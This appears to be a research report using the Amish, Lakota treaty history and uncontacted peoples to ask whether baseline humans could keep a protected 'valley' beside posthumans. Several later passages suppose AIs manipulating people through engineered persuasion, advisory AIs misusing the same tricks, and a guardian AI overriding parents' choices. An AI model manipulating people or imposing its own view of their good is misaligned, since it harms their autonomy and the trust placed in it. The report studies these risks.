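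The Amish also refuse to fight. From 1940, American draft law let conscientious objectors do civilian work instead, and the country has drafted nobody since 1973.

The most important case was about schooling. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers in Green County kept children aged 14 and 15 at home after eighth grade, and a county court fined each father $5. Their lawyer had proposed Pennsylvania's compromise, in which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week, but the state superintendent rejected it.

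In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to practise one's religion prevented Wisconsin from forcing Amish parents to send their children to high school. Only a public interest "of the highest order" could override a genuine religious claim. Expert witnesses, whom the state didn't contradict, testified that high school would take children away during the years when they learned Amish work and faith, and would eventually destroy the community. The state wanted schooling to produce capable, self-supporting citizens, but the Amish already managed this. None in Green County were known to have committed a crime or received public assistance, and none were unemployed. The parents were also asking for very little, since they accepted eight grades of school and objected only to one or two more years. Justice White wrote that he would have seen "a very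 different case" if they had rejected school altogether.

The protection in *Yoder* was narrow. Burger wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern values for secular reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, they would have had no claim. He also stressed their three centuries of history, and thought few other religious groups could make as strong a case. *Yoder* would not protect people in the valley who stay baseline because they like their lives, and that might be most of them.

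Wisconsin argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. The U.S. Supreme Court called this highly speculative, partly because the record contained no specific evidence that people were leaving. That part of the Court's reasoning looks weaker now. By Greksa and Korbin's count, about 30% of the Geauga Amish children born between 1928 and 1937 eventually left, most of them probably before the 1972 ruling. Justice Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children's own wishes should count.

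The Amish have also lost in court. Before *Yoder*, courts in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Kansas rejected similar claims about schooling in 1951, 1955 and 1966. Ten years after *Yoder*, an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish argued that his religion excused him from paying Social Security taxes on their wages. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *United States v. Lee* (1982) because it thought the tax system couldn't function if every denomination could claim exceptions. Congress has since exempted the wages of some employees, according to the Social Security Administration's *Services of Individuals Exempt from Social Security Taxes* (2004). In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that neutral laws that apply to everyone usually need no religious exceptions, although it did not overturn *Yoder*.

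The Amish won in the Supreme Court when their exemption had almost no effect on the majority, and lost when the judges feared that many others would want the same. The majority's record of leaving the Amish alone is therefore mixed. It has improved since the 1960s, but sixty years is a short time for a settlement that is supposed to last, and other minorities with written guarantees have been treated far worse.

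### How much separation depends on outsiders

The Amish depend on outsiders for lawyers because their rules bar high school and college. William Ball argued *Yoder* for them, and Seventh-day Adventists, Jewish organisations and the National Council of Churches filed briefs supporting them. The Amish also have no police or army of their own, though some serve in local volunteer fire companies. They use outside hospitals, but *Living the Good Life?* found markedly lower rates of hospital stays among the Amish in Lancaster County from 2002 to 2004 than among white Americans nationally.

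The Amish depend most heavily on markets. Ems met a furniture maker whose customers, mostly not Amish, had moved their ordering online. He didn't use the internet and risked losing them until he found a service that let him receive and answer emails by fax. He couldn't ask his customers to go back to paper. Each time the majority changes how it does business, the Amish have to find another workaround or lose income, so outsiders largely decide which questions the Amish must settle next in the Ordnung.

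### What writers on AI take from the Amish

Most writers who mention the Amish in discussions of AI want to borrow their way of making decisions. In Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), Ethan Zuckerman calls for "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what we want AI to do for us and whether the changes are worth the drawbacks. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes its title from a word in Neal Stephenson's fiction for a culture's deliberate choice of technologies. His spacefaring humans of the distant future make such choices about their own bodies and minds, on the principle that "each enhancement is an amputation". Ems also recommends deciding collectively how to use AI, but she warns against copying the whole Amish model, because Amish children get little formal education and shunning can be devastating.

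The Amish are good evidence for these writers' inference that a society can choose its technologies instead of accepting whatever comes along. But a community could choose wisely and still be unable to protect itself from neighbours who had chosen differently.

*You can always choose the buggy* (2026) argues that the Amish exist because modern America lets them. America has all the power, but this doesn't matter because it is indifferent to the Amish, and they "don't compete for anything that matters." The essay expresses doubt that the same would hold for AI.

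The doubt is reasonable, but indifference doesn't quite fit the history. Officials took a farmer's horses and fined three fathers for keeping teenagers at home because they wanted every worker insured and every child educated. They stopped when other Americans objected or a court ruled against them. Posthumans who cared about the valley's people might interfere for similar reasons, perhaps by insisting on treating a child's fatal illness with a therapy that the valley counts as enhancement. Baseline humans would need neighbours who could care about them without interfering.

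### Which Amish advantages would survive a large gap

The Amish have the same natural abilities as everyone else. Scholars who had studied their way of life could explain it to a judge, and he could understand it. An Amish bishop can also watch what smartphones do to his neighbours before deciding whether to allow them. This advantage disappears almost by definition once the neighbours are posthuman. Baseline humans couldn't judge posthuman lives in the same way, even though posthumans might still understand theirs very well.

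Being outvoted would matter less to baseline humans than one might expect. About one American in 800 is Amish, and roughly half of these are under 20, so the Amish could never have won a national election on schools or taxes. They won their exemptions because other people sympathised with them. Baseline humans with a thousandth of the votes would be no worse off in this respect, although they would need sympathy from minds much less like their own.

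Trade would probably not survive in its present form. Once machines had made ordinary human skills nearly worthless, the valley could sell only things that posthumans valued for being made by humans. Some posthumans might pay well for them, as people now do for handmade things, but the valley's economy would then depend on a taste that could change.

The Amish have been able to expand because much of rural America has a flat or falling population. They founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, often where farmland was cheap. Where land was short, many took up wage labour instead. Greksa and Korbin estimate that a farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a wage earner needs only two to four, to graze the family's horses. The valley might have neither option, because its boundary would be fixed and perhaps nobody outside would want to hire its people. If its population of twenty thousand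 grew at the rate the Amish population has since 2017, it would reach about 450,000 in a century. A high birth rate would make up for people leaving, but it would also fill the valley. The order would therefore have to let the domain grow, or the residents would have to have fewer children and persuade nearly all of them to stay.

People who leave the Amish can join a society of other humans. They may lack a high-school diploma, but they can learn to drive, find a job and marry a neighbour, and they can come back if it goes badly. Baseline humans could still be able to leave their community even if posthumans were far more capable, and rich posthumans might even make leaving easier. Returning would be much less certain. A baseline community might welcome back a daughter who had lived among posthumans for a year without changing her mind or body. If she had transformed, she might have to give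 up most of her memories and abilities to live under the community's rules, and she might no longer want what she wanted when she left. Young people would therefore have less chance than Amish teenagers to correct a mistaken choice.

The Amish case helps least with the test of whether the enforcer stays able and willing. The American government protects the Amish, but it also fined them and seized their property. It was willing to protect them partly because the rule they relied on also protected Adventists, Jews and other religious people, who had their own reasons to defend it. Baseline humans could try to copy this by relying on rights that posthumans want for themselves. But the farmers and builders who live near the Amish could not have defeated the United States in 1972 and still can't, so the Amish case doesn't show whether a government could keep up with neighbours who grow more powerful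 every year.

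## What happened to weaker peoples who held guaranteed territory?

The Amish own little that their neighbours badly want. The Lakota, the western branch of the Sioux, had a written guarantee for land that turned out to contain gold, and they lost the gold-bearing part within nine years of the guarantee.

### The Black Hills

The Lakota negotiated from a strong position. Their leader Red Cloud fought the United States over settlers' incursions in 1866 and 1867, and a historian writing in 1904 thought the United States conceded everything he had demanded in the peace that followed. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts the history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980).

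In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" and promised to keep unauthorised people out. No later treaty could cede any of this land unless three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed it. In return, the Sioux agreed not to attack settlers and gave up their right to occupy other territory, though they could still hunt on some of it.

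Rumours of gold in the Black Hills went back to the 1830s. In 1874 the Army sent Lieutenant Colonel George Custer there with close to a thousand soldiers and teamsters, and within seven weeks they had confirmed the rumours. Newspapers spread the story, and many Americans demanded that the government open the Hills to settlers.

At first the Army kept its side of the treaty. General Sheridan ordered his officers to stop prospectors by force, but said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux's rights. The government then tried to buy the Hills for $6 million, or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and wouldn't sell for less than $70 million. In November 1875 President Grant secretly decided the Army should stop resisting the miners, because he believed resistance "only increased their desire and complicated the troubles."

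That winter many Sioux were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed. The government ordered them back by the end of January, which the weather made impossible, and then sent the Army after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, and they came to depend on government rations. The treaty had promised rations for only four years. In August, Congress refused to pay for any more unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only 10% of adult men signed the resulting agreement, but Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877.

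The gold made the promise much harder to keep, because the government would have had to use soldiers against American citizens. It preferred to give the citizens what they wanted. No outsider could hold the United States to the treaty, since it was both a party and the only enforcer. By the tests set out earlier, the United States lost the will to enforce the treaty long before it had shown that it lacked the ability.

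Hunger caused much of the remaining loss of territory. A valley that relied on its neighbours for food, power or medicine would face the same kind of pressure, and the neighbours could apply it without sending anyone across the boundary.

### What survived of the claim

The Sioux couldn't sue over the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942. They tried again before a new commission and lost in 1954, but won a rehearing after blaming their former lawyer. In 1975 the Court of Claims wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history, but it held that its own 1942 ruling barred the claim that would have earned them interest. Congress removed that obstacle in 1978. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus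 5% interest a year.

That came to about $105 million, including about $88 million in interest. The courts used simple interest; if the 5% had compounded annually, the total would have been around $2.6 billion.

The Sioux had won a right to payment, but not to the land. The Court repeated an older rule that the government may take Indian land as long as it pays just compensation. The treaty had given the Sioux a veto, so they could hold out for $70 million or refuse to sell at any price. A century later, they had a claim only to what a court thought the land had been worth. The valley's charter would therefore need to say what happens after a violation, because if the only remedy is money, a rich enough neighbour can take the land and pay for it afterwards.

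The Sioux tribes have refused the money, which the Interior Department holds in trust. The president of the Oglala Sioux Tribe told Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, that his people would never sell their holy lands. The Oglala forgo the money despite high unemployment, which PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) put above 80% on their Pine Ridge Reservation. Nobody has published the fund's current balance. Nauman reports speculation that the interest alone exceeds $1 billion, while Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the whole fund above $2 billion. Some tribal members have sued for a share because they think the land will never come back.

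Others still hope to recover part of the land. By June 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota had backed drafting a bill to return federal land in the Black Hills, about 1.2 million acres according to Native News Online. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* explains that the draft leaves out private land and doesn't settle the treaty claim. NDN Collective, which campaigns for the return, also says that active mining claims cover about 17% of the Hills, so outsiders still want the minerals there.

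### A treaty that has held in court

Some treaty rights have held when someone else wanted the land. The company Simplot has long sought to swap land with the federal Bureau of Land Management so it could store more phosphate waste near Pocatello, Idaho. Courts have blocked the deal because the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes have treaty rights to the land, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026).

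These tribes could go to court before they lost the land, which the Sioux could not do in 1877. But Congress can still weaken or remove their protection. In December 2026 they were fighting an attempt to push the exchange through in a military budget bill. If the bill passes with the exchange in it, the 1980 ruling might help them get compensation, but probably not the land.

### Peoples who refuse contact

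Some Indigenous peoples avoid outsiders altogether. They know that other societies exist, and many have suffered violence or disease in earlier encounters. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Survival International, an advocacy group for these peoples, warns that nearly half the groups could disappear within ten years, and that logging, mining and other extraction threaten 96% of all the groups.

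The count itself is plausible. EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025), a reference article, gives 100 to 200. Survival estimated "at least 70" in 2000, and it attributes the rise to better evidence and to the pressure that drives people out of hiding.

Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, is more cautious. It recognises 114 groups but considers only 28 proven to exist, according to Agência Brasil (2025). A group generally needs official recognition to get a protected territory, so people who want the land have a reason to deny that anyone lives there. Survival accuses officials in Jair Bolsonaro's government of suppressing evidence of one group to open its forest to cattle ranching.

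#### Two islands under one law

The Sentinelese live alone on North Sentinel, an island about the size of Manhattan in India's Andaman and Nicobar archipelago. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from entering without official permission. The government itself was the main intruder from the 1960s to the late 1990s, when it sent contact missions. The islanders sometimes took the coconuts it offered but shot arrows at boats that came too close. India eventually gave up the missions and now monitors the island from a distance, under a policy it calls "eyes on, hands off".

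Since then the guarantee has mostly held. The Sentinelese killed two illegal fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, and an American missionary who landed in 2018. In 2025 the police arrested another American, who had left a can of cola on the beach. Dan Hashmonai (2026) reports for the Israeli broadcaster Reshet 13 that the man spent three weeks in an Indian jail and doesn't regret the trip. The islanders have done much of the enforcement themselves, but that wouldn't stop a government that wanted the island.

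The same regulation covers the Shompen of Great Nicobar, most of whom also refuse contact. The government is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city there, according to *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* (Khandekar and Nair, 2026). Survival notes that India's own 2015 policy on the Shompen warned against a major port.

North Sentinel and Great Nicobar are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this section. They are in the same archipelago, under the same government and regulation, but India wants a port only on Great Nicobar. The match isn't perfect, since Great Nicobar already has a few thousand settlers and some Shompen deal with them. Still, the comparison suggests that North Sentinel is safe largely because nobody powerful has found a use for it.

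Unwelcome help is another danger. In Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026), Manish Chandi, who spent decades working with the islands' tribes, says that misinformed welfare policies undermine their self-sufficiency.

#### Brazil's no-contact rule

Until the 1980s, Brazilian officials sought contact with isolated peoples, and even carefully prepared expeditions brought diseases to which those peoples had no immunity. Survival says that more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon typically die of disease. Over two-thirds of the Matis died within about twenty years of first contact in the mid-1970s. In 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a no-contact policy.

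Sydney Possuelo, the first head of Funai's unit for uncontacted peoples, told Survival that outsiders must not approach these peoples, who remain free to make contact themselves. The valley could use the same rule if its residents had as little resistance to posthuman persuasion as the Matis had to foreign diseases. The rule would keep the missionaries out and still let a daughter leave, although she would know very little about where she was going.

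International standards also require outsiders to get Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent before doing anything on their land. People who refuse contact can't give it, so Survival concludes that the law forbids all outside activity there. States don't always accept this conclusion. Peru still allows drilling and mining in such territories when it judges them to be in the national interest. A protective order could likewise treat any posthuman proposal that the residents can't understand as one they have refused, though they would then miss some good offers.

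Brazil's enforcement is slow and uneven. Survival finds that 88 of the country's uncontacted groups live on land with at least some legal recognition, an area of 75 million hectares that they share with Indigenous neighbours. The other 36 have no protected land. Full recognition of one territory, Uneiuxi, took 41 years.

The Kawahiva, who may number only several dozen, are one example of such delays. Reports of them reached the authorities in the 1980s, and Funai confirmed their existence in 1999. A temporary protection order followed in 2001. A judge overturned it in 2005 after lobbying by loggers and local politicians, but it was restored after a campaign. The same year, a prosecutor had 29 people, including a former governor and a senior policeman, detained on suspicion of involvement in killing Kawahiva, but the case stalled for lack of evidence. The justice ministry set the territory's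 borders in 2016. Ten years later, according to Survival International's *Kawahiva land demarcation, 2026* (2026), the process had moved another step but still needed President Lula's signature.

Lula's government has done more than its predecessor. Funai and Ministério dos Povos Indígenas' *Íntegra da resposta da Funai e do Ministério dos Povos Indígenas* (2026) reports that the government has ratified 20 Indigenous territories since 2023, covering 3.2 million hectares, after the process had stopped for years. In December 2024 the government also authorised Funai to recruit temporary staff to protect territories and isolated peoples, but the minutes of a Funai board meeting (2026) record administrative delays since then. Congress has meanwhile worked against these efforts, overriding presidential vetoes of parts of a 2025 law on environmental licensing. Funai's board discussed a proposal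 to challenge the law in court.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Value of the land to outsiders | Cost of protection | Divisions in the stronger society | Appeal to someone stronger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hills, 1868–1877 | Very high after 1874 | High: soldiers against citizens | Weak: officers enforced the treaty but favoured settlement | None | Land lost |
| Shoshone-Bannock treaty land | High, mainly to one company | Low: judges block a deal | Strong: courts against an agency and a company | Federal courts, subject to Congress | Held so far |
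| North Sentinel | Low | Low: one small island | Weak: little to argue over | None that could compel India | Held, with rare intrusions |
| Great Nicobar | High: port, airport and city | Mainly the loss of the project | Some: critics oppose the government | None that could compel India | Project going ahead |
| Kawahiva land | High: timber and pasture | High: remote forest, violent loggers | Strong: Funai and prosecutors against loggers and politicians | Regional court with no police | Partial protection |

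The value of the land fits the outcomes best, except in the Shoshone-Bannock case, where the pressure comes mainly from one company rather than from thousands of miners already on the ground. The effect of protection costs is harder to separate from that of land value, because valuable land attracts more intruders. But Great Nicobar shows that a guarantee can fail even when keeping it would save the government money, if the government expects to gain more by breaking it.

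Divisions among the strong helped most when one side had the legal power to stop the other in time. The generals who enforced the treaty while hoping for its repeal had no such power over the president. Congress and the courts did eventually act for the Sioux, but not until 103 years after the taking. The Sioux were numerous enough to survive that long, but a people of several dozen might not be.

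These cases offer very little evidence about whether appealing to someone stronger works, because none of the peoples had an outside protector that could overpower the state. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had violated the rights of two uncontacted peoples, the Tagaeri and Taromenane, by allowing oil extraction and illegal logging on their land, but the court has to rely on Ecuador to carry out the judgment. The cases show how well the strong keep their promises when they police themselves, but not whether a guardian stronger than everyone would do better.

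Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, especially since they weren't chosen at random. The Black Hills are famous partly because the betrayal was so blatant, so including them may make guarantees look less reliable than they are. A list of living uncontacted peoples has the opposite bias because it omits those who died out.

All the parties were also human, so the Sioux could win a battle, hire lawyers and argue in terms that judges understood. Loggers need years to clear a forest, which gives a slow government some chance to respond. The United States took almost nine years to undo its promise in the Black Hills, and minds that thought a thousand times faster would experience that much time in about three days.

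Other differences favour the valley. Posthumans might be able to guard its boundary with almost no effort, and they might want its land less than miners wanted the Black Hills, because they would have the rest of the universe to use. But the valley's founders couldn't know what posthumans might one day make from its soil and rock, just as the Americans who signed the treaty in 1868 didn't know how much gold the Hills contained.

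## Would people stay baseline, and who decides for their children?

The Lakota lost land they wanted to keep. The valley could also fail with its boundary intact, if its people left or if they stayed only because they had no way out. A guardian could keep the valley from emptying by closing the border, but that would imprison anyone who wanted to leave.

### Reasons to leave

Bostrom and Shulman list what advanced AI could offer humans, including perfect health, extreme longevity, sharper minds and "superhappiness". Health is probably the strongest attraction, since almost everyone in the valley will eventually have an illness that the people over the ridge could cure. But it attracts people most late in life, when their leaving does the valley least harm. If residents lived to 85 and all of them began leaving at 75, the population would fall by about an eighth, but births wouldn't fall,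 because the leavers would already have raised their children. Few residents would ever bury their parents, which would be odd. Knowing that they could leave at any age might even keep twenty-year-olds at home, since they could have fifty baseline years first and the longer life afterwards.

Work and status matter more to young people, whom a baseline community needs in order to last. A gifted mathematician there might spend ten years on a problem that a posthuman elsewhere had solved in a few hours. Some people wouldn't mind, just as chess players kept playing after computers began to beat them. But anyone who wanted to discover something new would probably have to leave.

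Each departure also changes the choice for the people left behind. Suppose the valley has a hundred families. One would leave even if nobody else did, another would leave once one family had gone, another once two had gone, and so on. All hundred end up leaving, though ninety-nine would have stayed if nobody else had left. If the family that was waiting for one departure had waited for two, only one family would have gone. One valley could therefore empty while another with almost identical residents kept nearly everyone. Decades of high retention, like that of the Amish, wouldn't guarantee high retention in the next decade.

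### When is leaving a free choice?

If every resident left freely, the settlement would end without anyone being wronged. A resident leaves freely if she roughly understands what she is choosing and could have kept living decently where she was.

Competitive pressure leaves people without a decent way to stay baseline. In a farming valley, the clinic may close because its doctors have uploaded, or outsiders may stop buying the valley's cheese. A farmer who wanted to stay then correctly concludes that she should leave. One test for this pressure is whether she would stay if she had her clinic and income back. If she would, the remedy is money, and the protective order could endow a clinic and a school that stay open however few people remain.

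Money doesn't protect her from engineered persuasion, which works on her judgment. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and that future neurotechnology could control human motivation directly. They also warn that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on some of them until an attack worked, then use it on the rest. This could also endanger people who never upload. The first resident to upload would provide a good model of how people from the valley think, and anyone who stole a copy could practise persuading it before trying to persuade that resident's cousins.

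Influence from relatives is harder to classify. A brother who calls every Sunday to say how happy he is isn't manipulating his sister, but he probably is if he has worked out which childhood memory will make her cry and mentions it for that reason. Relatives can also pressure people to stay, as when parents threaten never to speak to a daughter who leaves.

People have long disputed how much such costs matter for religious and cultural minorities. Kukathas thinks a community may restrict its members severely as long as they are free to leave. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* accepts that leaving can be extremely costly, but holds that "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom" (quoted in *The Inviolable Conscience*, Mises Review, 2005). He wants to protect the freedom to live by one's conscience, even for people who never examine their beliefs. *Illiberal groups in a liberal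 society* (Norton, 2003) recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Malaysia who knows little beyond his own district but has friends, family, skill and faith. The fisherman may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his view of the world, and so may the valley's farmers.

Susan Moller Okin replied that a right to leave has to be realistic. She argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that girls in many patriarchal groups get less schooling, marry young and learn to doubt their own judgment, so the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Fagan, in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, calls it "nonsense" to suppose that legal protection alone keeps exit possible, because leaving also takes resources and outsiders who will accept the newcomer. Posthumans could easily provide resources and acceptance, but they would find it harder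 to give people the confidence to leave.

Okin's standard is better for judging durability. If people stay because they can't imagine managing anywhere else, a full valley is no evidence that they choose to live there. Her standard also counts against sending leavers away with nothing, which can happen when a community owns its land jointly. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist group, hold their property in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two expelled members any share of their colony's assets.

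### A door that opens one way

A resident who stays can still transform later, but transforming may be irreversible. Suppose a resident has a 1% chance each year of a bad year, perhaps after a bereavement, in which she would transform if she could. Over sixty adult years, she has about a 45% chance of leaving for good, even though she would want to stay in almost all of those years. If the order required her to ask in two consecutive years before transforming, and bad years came at random, her chance of leaving would fall to about 0.6%. Someone with a settled wish to go would wait only one more year. In practice, bad years tend to come together, so the delay would work less well. People who are dying also can't wait a year.

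Becoming posthuman might also remove the wish to return. Bostrom and Shulman worry that people will change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then refuse to reverse the change because "the new motives are self-protective". Even if ten thousand former residents all said they were glad they left, we couldn't tell whether posthuman life was wonderful or the change had merely made them approve of it. The farmers' satisfaction is poor evidence too, since they have never tried the alternative. A posthuman who still remembers the valley has some advantage because she has lived both lives, but she compares them with her posthuman mind.

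The farmer can partly judge enhancement by whether her brother is healthy, keeps his promises and still visits. But she can't check what his new thoughts are like, or whether they are worth having. She would learn more by trying small, reversible enhancements one at a time, but she could do this only outside the valley, and only if its council promised to take her back.

### Safeguards against persuasion

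Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans might deal with extremely persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or "guardian AIs". This report calls these "go-betweens" because they would advise individuals, while the guardian enforces the whole order. A posthuman's offer would reach the farmer through her go-between, which would check the offer's claims and remove anything designed to exploit her. Until such defences work, Bostrom and Shulman would restrict the use of extreme persuasion altogether.

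A go-between clever enough to spot a posthuman's tricks could probably use the same tricks. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that people would struggle to verify that an AI was honest, and suggest chains of trust, in which each person relies on some authority who can check. The farmer's chain might include a cousin who studied outside. But if the go-betweens keep improving to match the posthumans, eventually no baseline human will be able to check them, so every chain will end with a posthuman.

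They also call for stricter standards of informed consent but don't specify any. The valley could require a year's wait, as in the example, and an interview with someone who gains nothing from the decision. No standard can make a farmer understand a life that is beyond her, but she could give informed consent to a first step that she understood and could reverse.

Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind observe the effects of a later change and then approve or veto it. Biological humans don't have this option. Suppose a woman saves a copy of herself on the day she uploads, and ten years later someone runs the copy and shows it what she has become. If the copy is horrified, the protective order might reverse the changes, but the woman she is now would lose ten years of her life against her will. The copy might also be horrified only because it didn't understand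 what it saw. She could instead save a copy before every small change and let each copy judge only the next step, but a hundred steps that each seemed reasonable could still produce someone the first copy would have hated.

The farmer has no saved state, and making one would mean scanning her brain, which might be the step she is unsure about. The nearest substitute is a letter she could write before leaving, listing the changes she would regard as a mistake.

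### A child who will die without enhancement

Suppose a nine-year-old baseline girl has a disease that will kill her within two years. Doctors outside her community can cure her, but only by rebuilding her brain in a way that would make her far more intelligent than any baseline human. Her parents, who love her, refuse the treatment.

In 1980, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg started from rights that only adults can exercise, such as choosing a religion. Children hold these as "rights-in-trust", which others must preserve until the child grows up. Others can violate these rights before the child is able to exercise them. For example, cutting off a baby's legs would violate his right to walk down the street, even though he can't walk yet. Feinberg's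 principle seems to favour the cure even though it would end the girl's chance of a baseline life, because death would end her chance of any life.

The principle is harder to apply to her healthy brother. Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach maturity with as many open options as possible. If posthumans have more options than baseline humans, parents might have to enhance every child, and the valley's baseline community would end within a generation. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg require only a reasonable range of options, which a valley childhood might provide. Millum objects that Feinberg's argument gives no way to decide which options belong in that range. He also denies that respect for someone's future autonomy can guide what we do now. If a friend lends you his pen today, you may use it even if he would refuse tomorrow.

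The case for treating the girl doesn't depend on this dispute about her future options. Feinberg also thought children had dependency rights, which *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) lists as rights to "food, clothing, shelter, care, and protection". The girl already has these rights, and they support treating her.

In his partial dissent in *Yoder*, Justice Douglas argued that the children should be heard. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified. She said that she was staying out of school because of her religion, so he voted for her father. He dissented over the other two fathers because nobody had asked their children. If a sufficiently mature child wanted to attend high school, he thought, the state might well be able to override the parents. He also cited a Texas custody decision that was reversed because the judge had refused to hear an eight-year-old. A guardian should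 therefore hear the girl, even though she is only nine.

If she wants the cure, her parents' case becomes much weaker. If she refuses it, the guardian has to decide whether she is mature enough for her refusal to count. Courts have faced this question with much older children. Carroll & O'Dea Lawyers' *Gillick competence, parens patriae and Jehovah's Witnesses* describes an Australian hospital that asked a court for permission to give a pregnant 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion if she needed one.

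Existing law would probably not let the parents decide alone. Even the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Yoder* said the state may limit parents' power if their decisions "jeopardize the health or safety of the child". An English judge approved a transfusion for a badly burned child of Jehovah's Witnesses (UK Human Rights Blog, *Judge orders blood transfusion for Jehovah's Witness child*, 2014). But that child could go home to the same family and way of life. If the valley excludes enhanced people, the cure would save the girl, but she would have to leave. The council could make an exception for cured children, which would mean admitting a posthuman pupil to the village school.

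On Okin's view, a right to leave at eighteen is worthless to a girl who will die at eleven. To have a realistic way out, she would need an adult outside her family who could tell her about the cure and take her to it. Norton agrees with much of Kukathas's book but makes an exception when parents fall below minimal standards of care. In that case, he writes, "the state ought to be able to exit the child."

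Kukathas (2018), in *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, says that outsiders may defend someone's freedom only with her authorisation, though she may give it afterwards. A rescuer could therefore take the girl, cure her, and be vindicated when she approved, even though the rescue had created the mind that approved. The same reasoning would let him take her healthy brother, who might be equally grateful. Later authorisation is a reasonable test when a rescuer pulls someone out of a river, but it fails when the rescue can produce the gratitude.

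In an earlier essay, Kukathas (2001) allows less room for rescue. He describes a "Federation of Liberty" whose communities may not attack each other but may treat their own members badly. Nobody has to return a person who escapes, but outsiders may not use force to get people out or demand to inspect the premises. Under these rules, the girl's survival would depend on whether she was well enough to walk over the ridge.

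Kukathas admits that such a federation could contain slavery, but he still tends to prefer it to a "Union of Liberty" that enforces freedom everywhere. A union needs a central judge, and the most powerful groups would probably capture that judge. In the valley's world, those groups are posthuman, and they might regard every unenhanced childhood as neglect.

They would have a good argument, too, because every child in the valley is ageing, which will kill nearly all of them before they reach a hundred, and only enhancement would stop it. If a fatal condition justifies taking the girl, it justifies taking everyone. But she will die before she is old enough to choose, whereas her brother can seek treatment for ageing at eighteen or at seventy. The order could therefore override parents only when a child would otherwise die, or permanently lose the capacity to choose, before adulthood.

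This exception should cover diagnosed illness but not statistical risk. If four children in every thousand died before eighteen, enhancing all newborns would save those four but also take the other 996 out of baseline life without their consent.

### Three rules for minors

The order could allow enhancement only for adults. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) applies Feinberg's principle to non-medical circumcision, and similar reasoning supports postponing any permanent change that can safely wait. The valley would keep its children until they could decide for themselves. But a child might lose something by waiting if enhancement works best on a young brain, and the sick girl would die without an exception. To enforce the rule, the guardian would have to examine children's bodies and medical records and decide whether each drug was a cure or an enhancement.

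A compulsory period outside, such as a year at eighteen, would make the choice better informed, though it would come too late for the girl. Justice White's opinion in *Yoder* gives a reason for something like this: the state may prepare children for lives other than their parents'. Some of the young people wouldn't come back, and unless families were large, the valley could sustain very few losses. They would also spend the year among the best persuaders in the world. This rule would be the most intrusive to enforce, because the guardian would have to know what their hosts said to them and whether their parents had threatened them before they left.

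Under parental control, families decide everything. *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values* (Robinson, 2017) defends a special place for parents in shaping their children, while *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) argues that parents have far fewer rights over their children than people generally think. Parental control wouldn't necessarily protect the valley, because parents could choose enhancement, and some would once their neighbours had.

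Parents could use neurotechnology to make a child incapable of wanting to leave, so the guardian would still have to check at least for that. It couldn't tell from the child's behaviour alone. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents, while French feminists saw only subordination.

| Rule | Cost to the community | Cost to the child | What the guardian inspects | The sick girl |
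|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement only from adulthood | Loses some young adults | Waits, perhaps for a worse result | Bodies, drugs and medical records | Dies, unless there is an exception |
| Compulsory period outside | Loses those who don't return | A year away, exposed to persuasion | Hosts' conversations and parents' threats | Dies before her turn |
| Parental control | Loses children whose parents enhance them | Lives or dies by the parents' choice | Alteration of children's motives | Dies, because her parents refuse |

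The adulthood rule, with the exception for children who would die before adulthood, requires the least of everyone. It works only if the guardian doesn't do whatever it thinks best for each child. A BMJ blog post describes a debate over whether courts should override parents whenever that serves the child's best interests, or only when the parents' decision would cause harm. A guardian that used the best-interests test and thought posthuman life was better would enhance every child in the valley. The guardian should therefore need evidence of serious harm before overriding parents, and growing up baseline shouldn't count as harm.

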